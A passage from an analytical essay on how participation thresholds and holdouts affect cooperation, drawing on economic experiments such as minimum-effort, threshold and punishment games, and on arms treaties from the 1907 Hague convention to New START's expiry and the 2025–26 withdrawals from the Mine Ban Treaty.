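| Same players, effort costly again | Lowest effort | 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs that stayed together | Lowest effort | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | Lowest effort | No clear trend |
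| Nine players | Median effort | Groups settled at their first-round median |

When the experimenters stopped charging for effort, nearly everyone in the large groups chose 7, so the groups had not failed earlier because they misunderstood the game. Once the charge returned, players dropped to the lowest effort level faster than before.

The number of players is enough to explain the difference. Suppose everyone chooses either 1 or 7. A player should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. With two players, each needs to be only 50 percent confident in the other, but with sixteen, each needs to be more than 95 percent confident in every one of the other fifteen, although the payoffs are the same. A disarmament rule that requires every state to comply would face this problem even if no state wanted to cheat.

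In the median game, a single timid player could no longer ruin the result for everyone else. The groups neither collapsed nor improved, and a group that started at 4 usually stayed at 4. This suggests that a rule that allows some holdouts can protect existing cooperation but does little to increase it.

Crawford had little doubt that other researchers could replicate these results. But Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the conclusion about large groups is based on seven independent observations. Because players in the same group influence one another, each group counts only once. Group size also matters among small groups. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six in a ten-round version of the game.

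Pairs that stayed together did better than pairs that kept changing. Crawford's explanation is that players in most of the treatments used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do, and only those in fixed pairs also seemed to choose in order to influence their partner. That gives some support to the view that someone has to disarm first. A player who chose 7 in a fixed pair could hope that their partner would notice and follow, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in 1991. In a group of sixteen, choosing 7 achieved nothing unless all fifteen others followed.

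Large groups can reach a good outcome if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), the economist Roberto Weber began with pairs and slowly added players until there were twelve. Some of these groups kept effort high as they grew, provided newcomers had seen the group's record. Groups that began with twelve players did badly. A disarmament pact might work better if it began with two or three states that trust one another and admitted others one at a time.

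The stakes in all these games were small. A player who trusted a large group and was disappointed lost 60 cents that round and could choose 1 in the next. In a public goods experiment in South Africa, Martin Kocher and colleagues found in 2008 that raising the stakes did not significantly change how much people gave or punished, but no player in that experiment could be ruined. A government that disarms alone may not get a second chance, so governments are likely to be more cautious than students. But governments can negotiate for years before they scrap anything, while van Huyck and colleagues did not let their players talk.

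### Naming the contributors

*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) studied the closest laboratory counterpart to version C. Seven people each received $5, which they could keep or give up. If at least a stated number gave up their money (three in some groups and five in others), each of the seven received $10, whether or not they had contributed.

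Under Palfrey and Rosenthal's condition, self-interested players who all behave alike will contribute only if their chance of being pivotal is at least one half. In a group of seven that needs three or five contributors, that chance never exceeds 33 percent, so theory predicts that nobody will contribute. Yet in experiments, groups whose members could not talk reached the required number 65 percent of the time. Slightly over half of the successful groups had more contributors than they needed.

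Groups whose members could talk succeeded every time, by agreeing exactly how many people would contribute and who they would be. Each chosen contributor then knew that the effort would fail without them, and that the other contributors were in the same position. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, showed that a player's best decision in this game depends on what they expect the others to do. Naming the contributors largely settles those expectations.

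This experiment gives some support for stating a number in advance, but it doesn't show that a number is enough. All the groups knew the number, and a third of those that could not talk still failed. The successful groups also named who would take part. Talking may have helped in other ways, by letting people make promises or get to know one another. Still, the result is evidence for naming a treaty's members, or at least for letting governments settle who they will be.

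In a 1986 follow-up, Robyn Dawes and colleagues compared two ways of making it easier to contribute. One refunded contributors if too few people gave. The other took the money from everyone once enough people had contributed, so that nobody could profit by staying out. The refund made little difference, while removing the advantage of staying out raised contributions considerably. This suggests that the temptation to let others contribute was a bigger obstacle than the fear of wasting $5. An entry-into-force clause is only a kind of refund, so drafters who rely on one may leave the bigger obstacle in place. But a government that might lose a war would probably care much more about the refund than a person who might lose $5.

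People also give more when the benefit is larger relative to the contributions needed to get it. Experimenters measure this with the step return, the benefit to the whole group divided by the total contribution needed. The step return is about 2.8 in the seven-person game when five must contribute, and about 7 in version C.

The most recent evidence also suggests that thresholds are useful. *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, a 2026 conference presentation of ongoing work by Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, compares an ordinary public goods game with games that have a minimum total contribution. In some of these, players also suffer a loss if they miss the minimum. Among 624 participants, thresholds raised contributions, and adding the possible loss raised them further. Personal norms, expectations and perceived incentives helped explain people's choices about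 equally well with and without a threshold. So thresholds seem to change what people think is right and worthwhile, but not how they decide based on those views.

### When missing the target brings a disaster

Adding the risk of a loss makes these games more like disarmament, whose main benefit is avoiding war. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a climate account. If the group's total reached 120 euros, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability the experimenters had announced at the start.

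| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Average left if everyone gives 20 euros | Average left if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

With a 10 percent risk, it made sense for the group to fail. The result in the first row is more worrying, because half of the groups missed the target even though everybody knew it, a fair share was easy to work out, and failure was almost certain to leave them with nothing. The groups that failed generally gave nearly enough and then lost the rest. A stated target therefore helps only if the parties can also agree on their shares and make up the difference when somebody falls short.

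The players in these groups were equals, unlike states. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues ran a similar game with both equal groups and groups in which some players started richer than others. Without communication, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. When players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, the figures rose to seven and six. In successful unequal groups, the rich players tended to show early on that they would give more. This modestly supports the view that someone has to move first, and it suggests that the states with the largest arsenals should do so.

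### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In McBride's theory, uncertainty about the threshold could either help or harm. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effects of this uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to twenty chips, the first ten costing 10 cents each and the rest 1 euro each. Each contributed chip paid every player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost 15 euros.

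Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Other groups knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and almost all of them fell short of the threshold the experimenters then drew.

The incentives explain why. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs the player who contributes it 1 euro but is worth only 20 cents to that player, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents as a direct return. It is worth 2 euros to the group as a whole. Uncertainty therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, whereas without it the players had a coordination problem in which each could see that their own last few chips were decisive.

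In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found a dividing line below which players had a strong incentive to coordinate and often avoided disaster. When the range was wider, they nearly always failed. At the prices above, a player personally gains from buying an extra chip only if the range is narrower than about sixteen chips.

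This is the best laboratory evidence against the view that the required number can stay open. It does not directly test that view, because the players were uncertain about the provision threshold, and a treaty can state a required number even when nobody knows the provision threshold. But players in the 2012 experiment could propose a group target and pledge contributions before they chose, and the groups that faced a wide range of possible thresholds still failed. Their pledges were not binding, and they often gave less than they had pledged. A stated threshold can probably substitute for an unknown provision threshold only if the treaty does not take effect until the stated threshold is met.

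How much this matters for disarmament depends on the kind of uncertainty governments face. Nobody knows how many states would have to give up nuclear weapons before the risk of war dropped sharply, and there may be no such number. If there isn't, governments are like the players who faced the wide range, and they need something besides the danger to make each of them pivotal.

### Whether people will pay to punish free riders

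In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter used groups of four with the same tokens and payoffs as the Zurich study. In ten rounds, subjects could pay to reduce other members' earnings after seeing what each had given. They also played ten rounds without this option. In some sessions the groups changed every round, so punishers had nothing to gain if the people they punished gave more afterwards.

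People punished anyway, and punishment raised contributions. In the groups whose members changed, the average contribution rose from about 20 percent of the tokens without punishment to nearly 60 percent with it. In the groups that stayed together, it rose from under 40 percent to about 85 percent. Without punishment, contributions declined from round to round, as usual.

These results strongly support the view that holdouts must be penalized for staying out. They also suggest that second-order free-riding, the temptation to leave the punishing to others, is less of an obstacle than the theory implies, because enough participants were so angry with free riders that they punished them at their own expense. Governments may be less easily moved by anger, and a trade embargo costs them much more than the few tokens participants spent on punishment.

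The larger difference is that the people who were punished could not immediately retaliate. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which they could. Players became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation was much weaker than when retaliation was impossible. Armed holdouts could retaliate too, so penalties are most likely to resemble those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment when many states impose them together on a holdout that depends on those states.

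### Punishing more when cooperation is common

Hardly any group of states would start with full cooperation, so it matters whether people punish holdouts when holdouts are the majority. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment*, tested this in an online experiment with 999 Americans, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player got 18 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. A lone defector got 25 and the partner got 9. Each player could then spend up to 10 points to punish a partner who had defected, and every point spent took 3 from the partner.

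Before learning what their partner had done, about half of the participants said how much they would punish at each level of cooperation among fifty earlier players. The rest said how much they would punish at each level of punishment among those players. The earlier players' choices did not affect anyone's earnings in the current game, so they mattered only as a sign of what was normal.

In the first half of the sample, 36 percent never punished. Of those who did, a third punished more as cooperation became more common, which Li and colleagues call norm enforcement. In the other half, many punished more when others had punished more, which they call conformist punishment. Another group punished equally whatever the earlier players had done. In *Conditional punishment*, an earlier version of the paper, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) report that the cooperators in this group most often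 spent 8 points, the amount that leaves a cooperator and a defecting partner with the same earnings.

Norm enforcers spent an average of 1.6 points punishing a defector when fewer than 5 percent of earlier players had cooperated, and 6.3 points when more than 95 percent had. This took 4.8 points from the defector in the first case and 18.9 in the second. Defecting gains a player 7 points whatever the partner does, so the smaller penalty is too small to deter anyone. Like the disarmed states that punish holdouts in version B, norm enforcers can keep a cooperative group together but are of little use in starting one.

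Li and colleagues also built a model in which people cooperate if they expect more than half of the others to punish defectors, and conditional punishers punish above the same level. If mistakes are very rare, the group cooperates in the long run when people who always punish outnumber those who never do. Conditional punishers affect how the group reaches that outcome. Conformist punishers help cooperation start, since a few people who always punish can prompt them to punish too, and norm enforcers help keep cooperation high.

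The first few states to disarm therefore can't count on much help against holdouts if other governments condemn keeping the weapons only once it has become unusual. They need at least some partners who will penalize holdouts regardless of what everyone else is doing.

### Institutions that holdouts can refuse to join

A treaty with penalties usually binds only those who sign it. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let players in groups of four decide whether to join an organization that would make its members contribute everything they had. Those who joined then voted on whether to set it up, and outsiders could still give nothing.

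In one version, each player had 20 tokens, and each token contributed was worth 0.4 to everybody. If three players formed an organization, each would get 24 tokens, less a small charge for running it, while the outsider would get 44. If all four joined, each would get 32. Three self-interested players should therefore accept the smaller organization, because 24 is better than the 20 they would keep without one, and the fourth should expect this and stay out.

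Players often voted down an organization that would have benefited its members but left somebody free to exploit them, and most of the organizations they did set up included all four players. This partly answers the objection that signatories would go ahead without a holdout if a smaller treaty still made them better off. At least with small stakes, many people would rather have no agreement than one that rewards a holdout, and a potential holdout who knows this has a reason to join. This preference makes a requirement of unanimity more believable than self-interest alone would suggest, but also more dangerous, because a group that won't be exploited by one holdout may end up with no agreement.

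Other experiments on coalitions have had mixed results. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm largely confirm the theory's pessimistic predictions about voluntary coalitions. But when every player had to take part in talks on the lowest common denominator, groups often came close to the best possible outcome.

In van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, the lowest choice also determined everybody's benefit, but anyone who had chosen more than the lowest paid for the difference. If the lowest proposal instead sets what everybody must do, a player loses nothing by proposing a high figure when someone else proposes a low one. Disarmament talks could copy this rule, with each government proposing a ceiling on warheads and all of them accepting the highest ceiling proposed. The difficulty is getting holdouts to join the talks, because nobody can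 make a nuclear power take part the way an experimenter can make students take part.

### Penalties that keep a bad norm in place

Penalties can also protect the arrangement that a disarmament rule is meant to replace. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler had groups choose repeatedly between two actions. Players lost money when they failed to match the others. At first most players preferred the customary action, but the experimenters gradually changed the payoffs until most would have been better off if everyone had switched.

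In 96 percent of cases, a threshold model much like Granovetter's correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm. That is impressive for a model of this kind, but the researchers had set the payoffs themselves, an advantage no government has.

When the penalty for departing from a norm was high, groups kept to the norm even after it had become bad for nearly all of their members. Many groups did so even when the players could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. An alliance might similarly penalize a member that disarmed early, by treating it as unreliable and withdrawing protection, even after most of the allies had privately come to prefer disarmament.

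The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than the others did. But a few such people were not enough to change most groups. Most groups switched with the help of an intervention that gave the players a common understanding of what they would gain by changing together.

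## What arms treaties show about thresholds and holdouts

Governments negotiating over weapons risk far more than students playing for a few euros, so treaties are better evidence of what states will accept. But treaties are poor experiments because drafters chose each condition to suit a particular weapon and set of rivals. A treaty that failed might have failed under any condition. The table compares the main cases.

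| Treaty | Stated threshold | Important holdouts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague convention on land war, 1907 | Every state fighting in a given war | Serbia and Montenegro in 1914 | Later conventions omit the condition |
| Geneva Protocol on gas, 1925 | None, but many parties reserved a right to retaliate | Japan until 1970, the United States until 1975 | In force |
| London Naval Treaty, 1936 | For its limit on guns, all five signatories of a 1922 treaty | Japan | Ended with the Second World War |
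| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 65 ratifications | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Nine of the 44 | Not in force |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 40 ratifications | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | In force, but five European states have left |

### Rules that lapsed if one belligerent stayed out

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed on rules for land warfare, including humane treatment of prisoners and a ban on poison. Article 2 of *Convention (II) with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War* bound only the parties to the rules, and only until a state outside the convention joined either side of a war. The 1907 version, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Concept of Combatancy*, applied "only if all the belligerents are parties". Lawyers call such a condition a general participation clause.

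The clause meant that no army had to fight under restrictions that one of its enemies could ignore. But it also released the parties from their obligations to each other if even one country outside the treaty entered the war. A government that found the rules inconvenient could have escaped them by recruiting a small ally that had never ratified.

When war broke out in 1914, Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified the 1907 convention, so it did not formally apply to any state in the war. (Both had ratified the 1899 convention, which contained much the same rules.) A 1906 convention on wounded soldiers had a similar clause, and Montenegro, one of the smallest states in the war, had not joined it. In theory this released Germany, France, Britain and Russia from their promises to care for each other's wounded. None of them claimed to be released, and they generally kept the rules.

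So states can keep following a treaty's rules even when its participation threshold has not been met and the rules are not legally binding. One explanation is that the belligerents felt a duty to the wounded that did not depend on Montenegro's participation. Another is that each side held thousands of the other's soldiers and had good reason to fear reprisals. Armies also gain very little by mistreating prisoners, so restraint is easier than giving up a useful weapon.

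### Why the Geneva Conventions dropped the clause

Two conventions of 1929 changed the rules so that their parties remained bound toward one another even if an outsider joined the war, a principle for which the 1949 Geneva Conventions are better known. Under the 1929 texts, the parties still owed nothing to the outsider. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and German leaders used this as an excuse for their treatment of Soviet prisoners, about three million of whom died.

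In 1946 the international tribunal at Nuremberg had to consider the old Hague clause because several belligerents had never joined the 1907 convention. The judges avoided deciding whether the clause applied by holding that the convention's rules had become customary law by 1939 and so bound everyone.

The diplomats who met in 1949 wanted to deal with outsiders directly. Canada proposed that a party go first, applying the conventions to an outside enemy from the start and stopping only if that enemy broke them. Belgium proposed that the party wait, with no obligation to the enemy until the enemy accepted the conventions. The conference could agree on neither proposal and adopted a compromise requiring a party to apply the conventions to an outsider that "accepts and applies" them.

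The Red Cross, which had prepared the drafts, read this wording generously. It thought a party should apply the conventions as soon as fighting began and give the enemy time to respond, since this would encourage the enemy to accept them, while delay would give it a pretext for refusing. The conventions also forbid reprisals against the wounded and prisoners, so a party may not mistreat them even if the enemy does. The duty was owed to the wounded soldier, who needed care whether or not his government had ratified the conventions.

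All 196 states that could reasonably join have now ratified the four Geneva Conventions. Armies still break them often, but no belligerent can cite a small holdout as its excuse. This is a success for unconditional rules, but it probably does not carry over to disarmament, because scrapping missiles may weaken an army in a way that caring for wounded prisoners hardly does.

### Forty-four named states

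The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states had nuclear technology when governments were negotiating the treaty (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*).

Nine of the 44 ratifications that the nuclear test-ban treaty needs to enter into force are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, which completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation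 in Pacific region* (2026). Tonga is not one of the 44 required states, so the number still missing did not change.

Some nuclear powers wanted the list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could still test. India objected to a clause that pressured it to join a treaty it had rejected, and it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament as well. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote was enough to adopt it. India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it could still block its entry into force.

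The risk of an accidental failure also grows as the list gets longer. If each of the 44 states had a 5 percent chance of failing to ratify, as assumed earlier for ten states, all 44 would ratify only about 10 percent of the time. For even odds of success, each would need a better than 98 percent chance of ratifying.

The clause gives each of the nine a veto but little reason to ratify. If one ratified, the treaty would still have to wait for the other eight. The U.S. Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, and every later administration could have pointed out that a yes vote would not bring it into force. Supporters of American ratification reply that it might lead China and then others to ratify. That prediction may be right, but nothing in the treaty would make other governments react that way.

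The states that have ratified cannot lower the number on their own. The treaty allows them to hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, and they have done so since 1999. If the drafters had required any 65 ratifications instead, the treaty would have been in force within about five years. It would still not have bound the United States or China, so the drafters had to choose between a treaty that took effect and one that covered the states that mattered most.

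### Moratoria that hold without the treaty

The test ban has never taken legal effect, but nuclear tests have become rare. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, counts more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, The Korea Times reported. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them had signed it. India and Pakistan stopped after 1998, and North Korea's last known test was in 2017.

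The older nuclear powers rely on voluntary moratoria on testing, and Russia's is explicitly conditional on others' restraint. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Moscow promised not to test as long as the United States refrains, and warned of "appropriate and proportional countermeasures" if any country resumes. Russia gave a similar reason for withdrawing its ratification of the test ban treaty. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) says that Russia wanted equal footing with the United States, whose first Trump administration had said it would not seek ratification.

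These moratoria support the view that states can match one another without a treaty in force, but the treaty has helped them do it. Its preparatory commission is building a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Floyd said in an interview with Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that the network was more than 90 percent ready and already collecting data. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, just after withdrawing its ratification. Governments can therefore usually see whether their rivals are keeping to the moratorium, but they cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia.

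Perhaps the moratoria last mainly because the powers that observe them no longer need to test. The United States tested about a thousand times before 1992 and now studies its warheads with computers and laboratory experiments. China has tested fewer than fifty times. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed experts who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. If they are right, the United States is in something like version A, the assurance game, since it does better by refraining as long as others refrain. North Korea, which had a new weapon to develop and much more to learn, tested six times.

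Matching also depends on the parties agreeing about what they have seen. In late October 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that people could not tell whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. He has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

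So the United States may test if Russia does, and Russia may test if the United States does. Neither policy causes trouble unless one government wrongly concludes that the other has tested. Very small underground explosions are hard to detect, so a false accusation could set off a round of tests that neither side had planned. France and the United States faced a similar problem in the earlier example, when they made separate estimates of deaths in Syria. For nuclear tests, a shared monitoring network already exists, but it is least useful for the smallest tests, which are the ones in dispute.

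### Gas and the right to retaliate

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations that turned the ban into a promise not to use these weapons first. They would observe it only toward other parties, and it would cease to bind them toward any enemy that broke it or whose allies did.

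A promise of this kind binds from the first day. It needs no stated threshold, because the conduct of the states in each war determines whether it still applies. It also gives every party a reason to keep gas weapons so that it can retaliate. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying mustard gas for use in retaliation, and the gas killed dozens of sailors.

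Germany and its European enemies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although all had large stocks. The Geneva Protocol may be only part of the reason. Officers disliked a weapon that drifted with the wind and slowed their own advance. The German army also depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

The cases where states did use gas suggest that fear of retaliation was the main restraint. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. Iraq had been a party for half a century when it used gas against Iran in the 1980s. In each case the victim had little or no gas of its own when the attacks began. The legal condition did not protect Ethiopia, which had complied with the protocol but had no way to retaliate against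 Italy.

### A gun limit that waited for Japan

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 has perhaps the clearest conditional clause in any arms treaty. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches. If any of the five powers that had signed the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept this limit by April 1937, the maximum would rise to 16 inches. Japan, which had walked out of the conference, refused to accept the limit, so the maximum rose.

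The condition worked as the drafters intended, and all three parties were free to match Japan. But they had to design ships before they knew what Japan would do. The Americans hedged by designing battleships that could carry either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and switched to the larger size in 1937. Britain needed its new ships quickly and had already ordered 14-inch guns, so its five *King George V* battleships kept them and had smaller guns than their American and Japanese contemporaries. Even a short wait for others can leave a government at a disadvantage if it has to commit itself before they decide.

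The treaty also had an escalator clause, which allowed the parties to exceed its limits if an outsider did. They had to notify one another and depart from the limits only as far as necessary. In early 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the treaty maximum. The three governments invoked the clause and in June agreed on a new maximum of 45,000 tons.

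An escalator has an advantage over the Hague clause because one holdout loosens the limits without abolishing them. It gave the parties a common ceiling even after Japan had refused to cooperate. But it did not restrain Japan, which was already building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The threat to respond in kind was weak because Japanese planners thought that the United States could not match such ships without making them too wide for the Panama Canal.

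Probably no other threshold would have saved the treaty either. Japan wanted a fleet as large as Britain's and the United States', and neither country would agree to that. Japan had already given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty by the time of the London conference, so it held out by choice and not out of fear that others would cheat.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. It also describes reports of an informal deal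 to observe the limits for six months. Putin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal.

The two sides had already spent three years under something close to the arrangement Putin proposed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that both said they were still observing the numerical limits after Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023. Putin was therefore asking for little that was new, so his offer revealed little about Russian intentions. His proposal didn't restore inspections, so the United States would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check Russia's compliance.

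The main governments disagreed about who had to take part, and each has a different condition. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

| Government | What it asks of others |
|---|---|
| Russia | The United States keeps the old limits; a wider treaty covers Britain and France |
| United States | A new treaty covers China |
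| China | The United States and Russia make large cuts first |

Each of these conditions is understandable on its own. AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each, so China has little reason to accept limits now. The United States fears being bound by limits while China builds up its arsenal. But no government's condition can be met until another government acts.

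Nothing has broken the circle so far. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two sides were not in dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but announced no agreement on arsenals, and that China still wanted the other two to cut first. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that they set no timetable.

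New START counts against the idea that the number of participants can safely stay open. In 2010, the United States and Russia were willing to sign it without any other country. By 2026 the United States had decided that China had to be included, and nothing in the treaty settled whether it was right. A stated number would not have settled this either, because the dispute is over which states to include. Insisting on China's participation could also be an excuse, since a government that wanted to expand its own arsenal could count on China to refuse.

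### Sixty-five ratifications and a trade ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect but, unlike the Test Ban Treaty, did not require any particular state to ratify. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification in October 1996, and the convention took effect 180 days later, on April 29, 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, was among the first 65.

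The fixed date put pressure on the holdouts. Once the convention was in force, outsiders would have no seat on its governing council, and none of their citizens could serve as inspectors. From April 2000, parties would also have to stop trading with outsiders in certain chemicals that have civilian uses but can also go into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Russia ratified it that November.

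The United States was never pivotal to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was going ahead without it, and that seems to have helped ratification. A senator who voted against the convention could only keep the United States out, whereas one who voted against the Test Ban Treaty could expect to stop the whole treaty. This is how external penalties are supposed to work, and it avoids the veto that a list of required parties gives to each country on it.

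By 2025 the convention had 193 parties, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying the last stockpile that any party had declared. Parties promise not to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, so they have given up the right to retaliate in kind that many of them reserved in 1925.

It is harder to say how much of this success comes from the threshold and the trade ban. In 1985, more than a decade before the convention took effect, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. Gas masks and protective suits had made chemical weapons less useful against a modern army, old shells were leaking, and a nuclear power had other ways to deter an attack. Losing $600 million, about one percent of the industry's exports, could hardly have persuaded the United States to give up a weapon it thought essential.

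Like Scott Barrett, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. If so, high compliance is no evidence that more demanding agreements could work without serious penalties.

The remaining holdouts fit this explanation. Egypt has linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel signed but has not ratified, and North Korea never signed. For all three, a limit on chemical imports matters little compared with what they see as a military need. Syria joined in 2013, but only after the United States threatened to bomb it for a sarin attack near Damascus. International inspectors later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons, so in 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights.

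### The ozone treaty as a comparison

Supporters of trade penalties most often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To enter into force, it needed ratification by eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Eleven small consumers could not meet this requirement, as they could have under a simple count, but no single country had a complete veto.

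Parties then had to stop buying the chemicals from outsiders, and later stop selling to them. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer trading partners left, so holding out became less attractive. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol. Parties have rarely had to impose the penalties, as one would expect if the threat worked.

China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay to fix a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. They joined in the early 1990s, after the parties had set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra expenses. A penalty alone might eventually have brought them in, but by making them worse off.

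The incentives also made cooperation unusually easy. A 1980s study by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would lose by phasing out the chemicals, even if it acted alone. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and some expected to profit from them. A large party that gains by going first is in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Arms control seldom has such a party, and there is no cheap substitute for a weapon that a government believes it needs to survive.

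### Land mines without the main powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, to take effect. Canada and a group of mostly middle-sized countries negotiated it outside the usual UN forum, where any government could have blocked it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 122 countries signed in the first two days. The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than most arms treaties.

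The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Its parties nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for many years most countries outside the treaty used few new ones. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The treaty's supporters argue that it made mines shameful even for governments that had not signed, as Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread would predict.

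A less flattering explanation is that mines had little military value for most parties and mainly killed their own farmers and children. A country at peace with its neighbors gains by clearing its mines whatever Russia or China does. Such states did not need a conditional rule, and a low threshold let them go ahead together.

Finland, by contrast, has a border of about 1,300 kilometers with Russia, had long relied on mines to defend it, and joined the Ottawa Convention only in 2012. It then destroyed roughly a million mines. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Finland and its neighbors to reconsider, and in 2025 five states that border Russia decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland followed on January 10, 2026, as UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reported. Poland's withdrawal took effect on February 20.

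These states had disarmed while the rival they feared most stayed armed. The treaty had no escalator clause that would have let them relax some restrictions in response to Russia while keeping others, so they had to comply fully or leave. The stated threshold of 40 had nothing to do with the personal thresholds of Russia's neighbors, for whom Russia's absence mattered more than the participation of a hundred other states.

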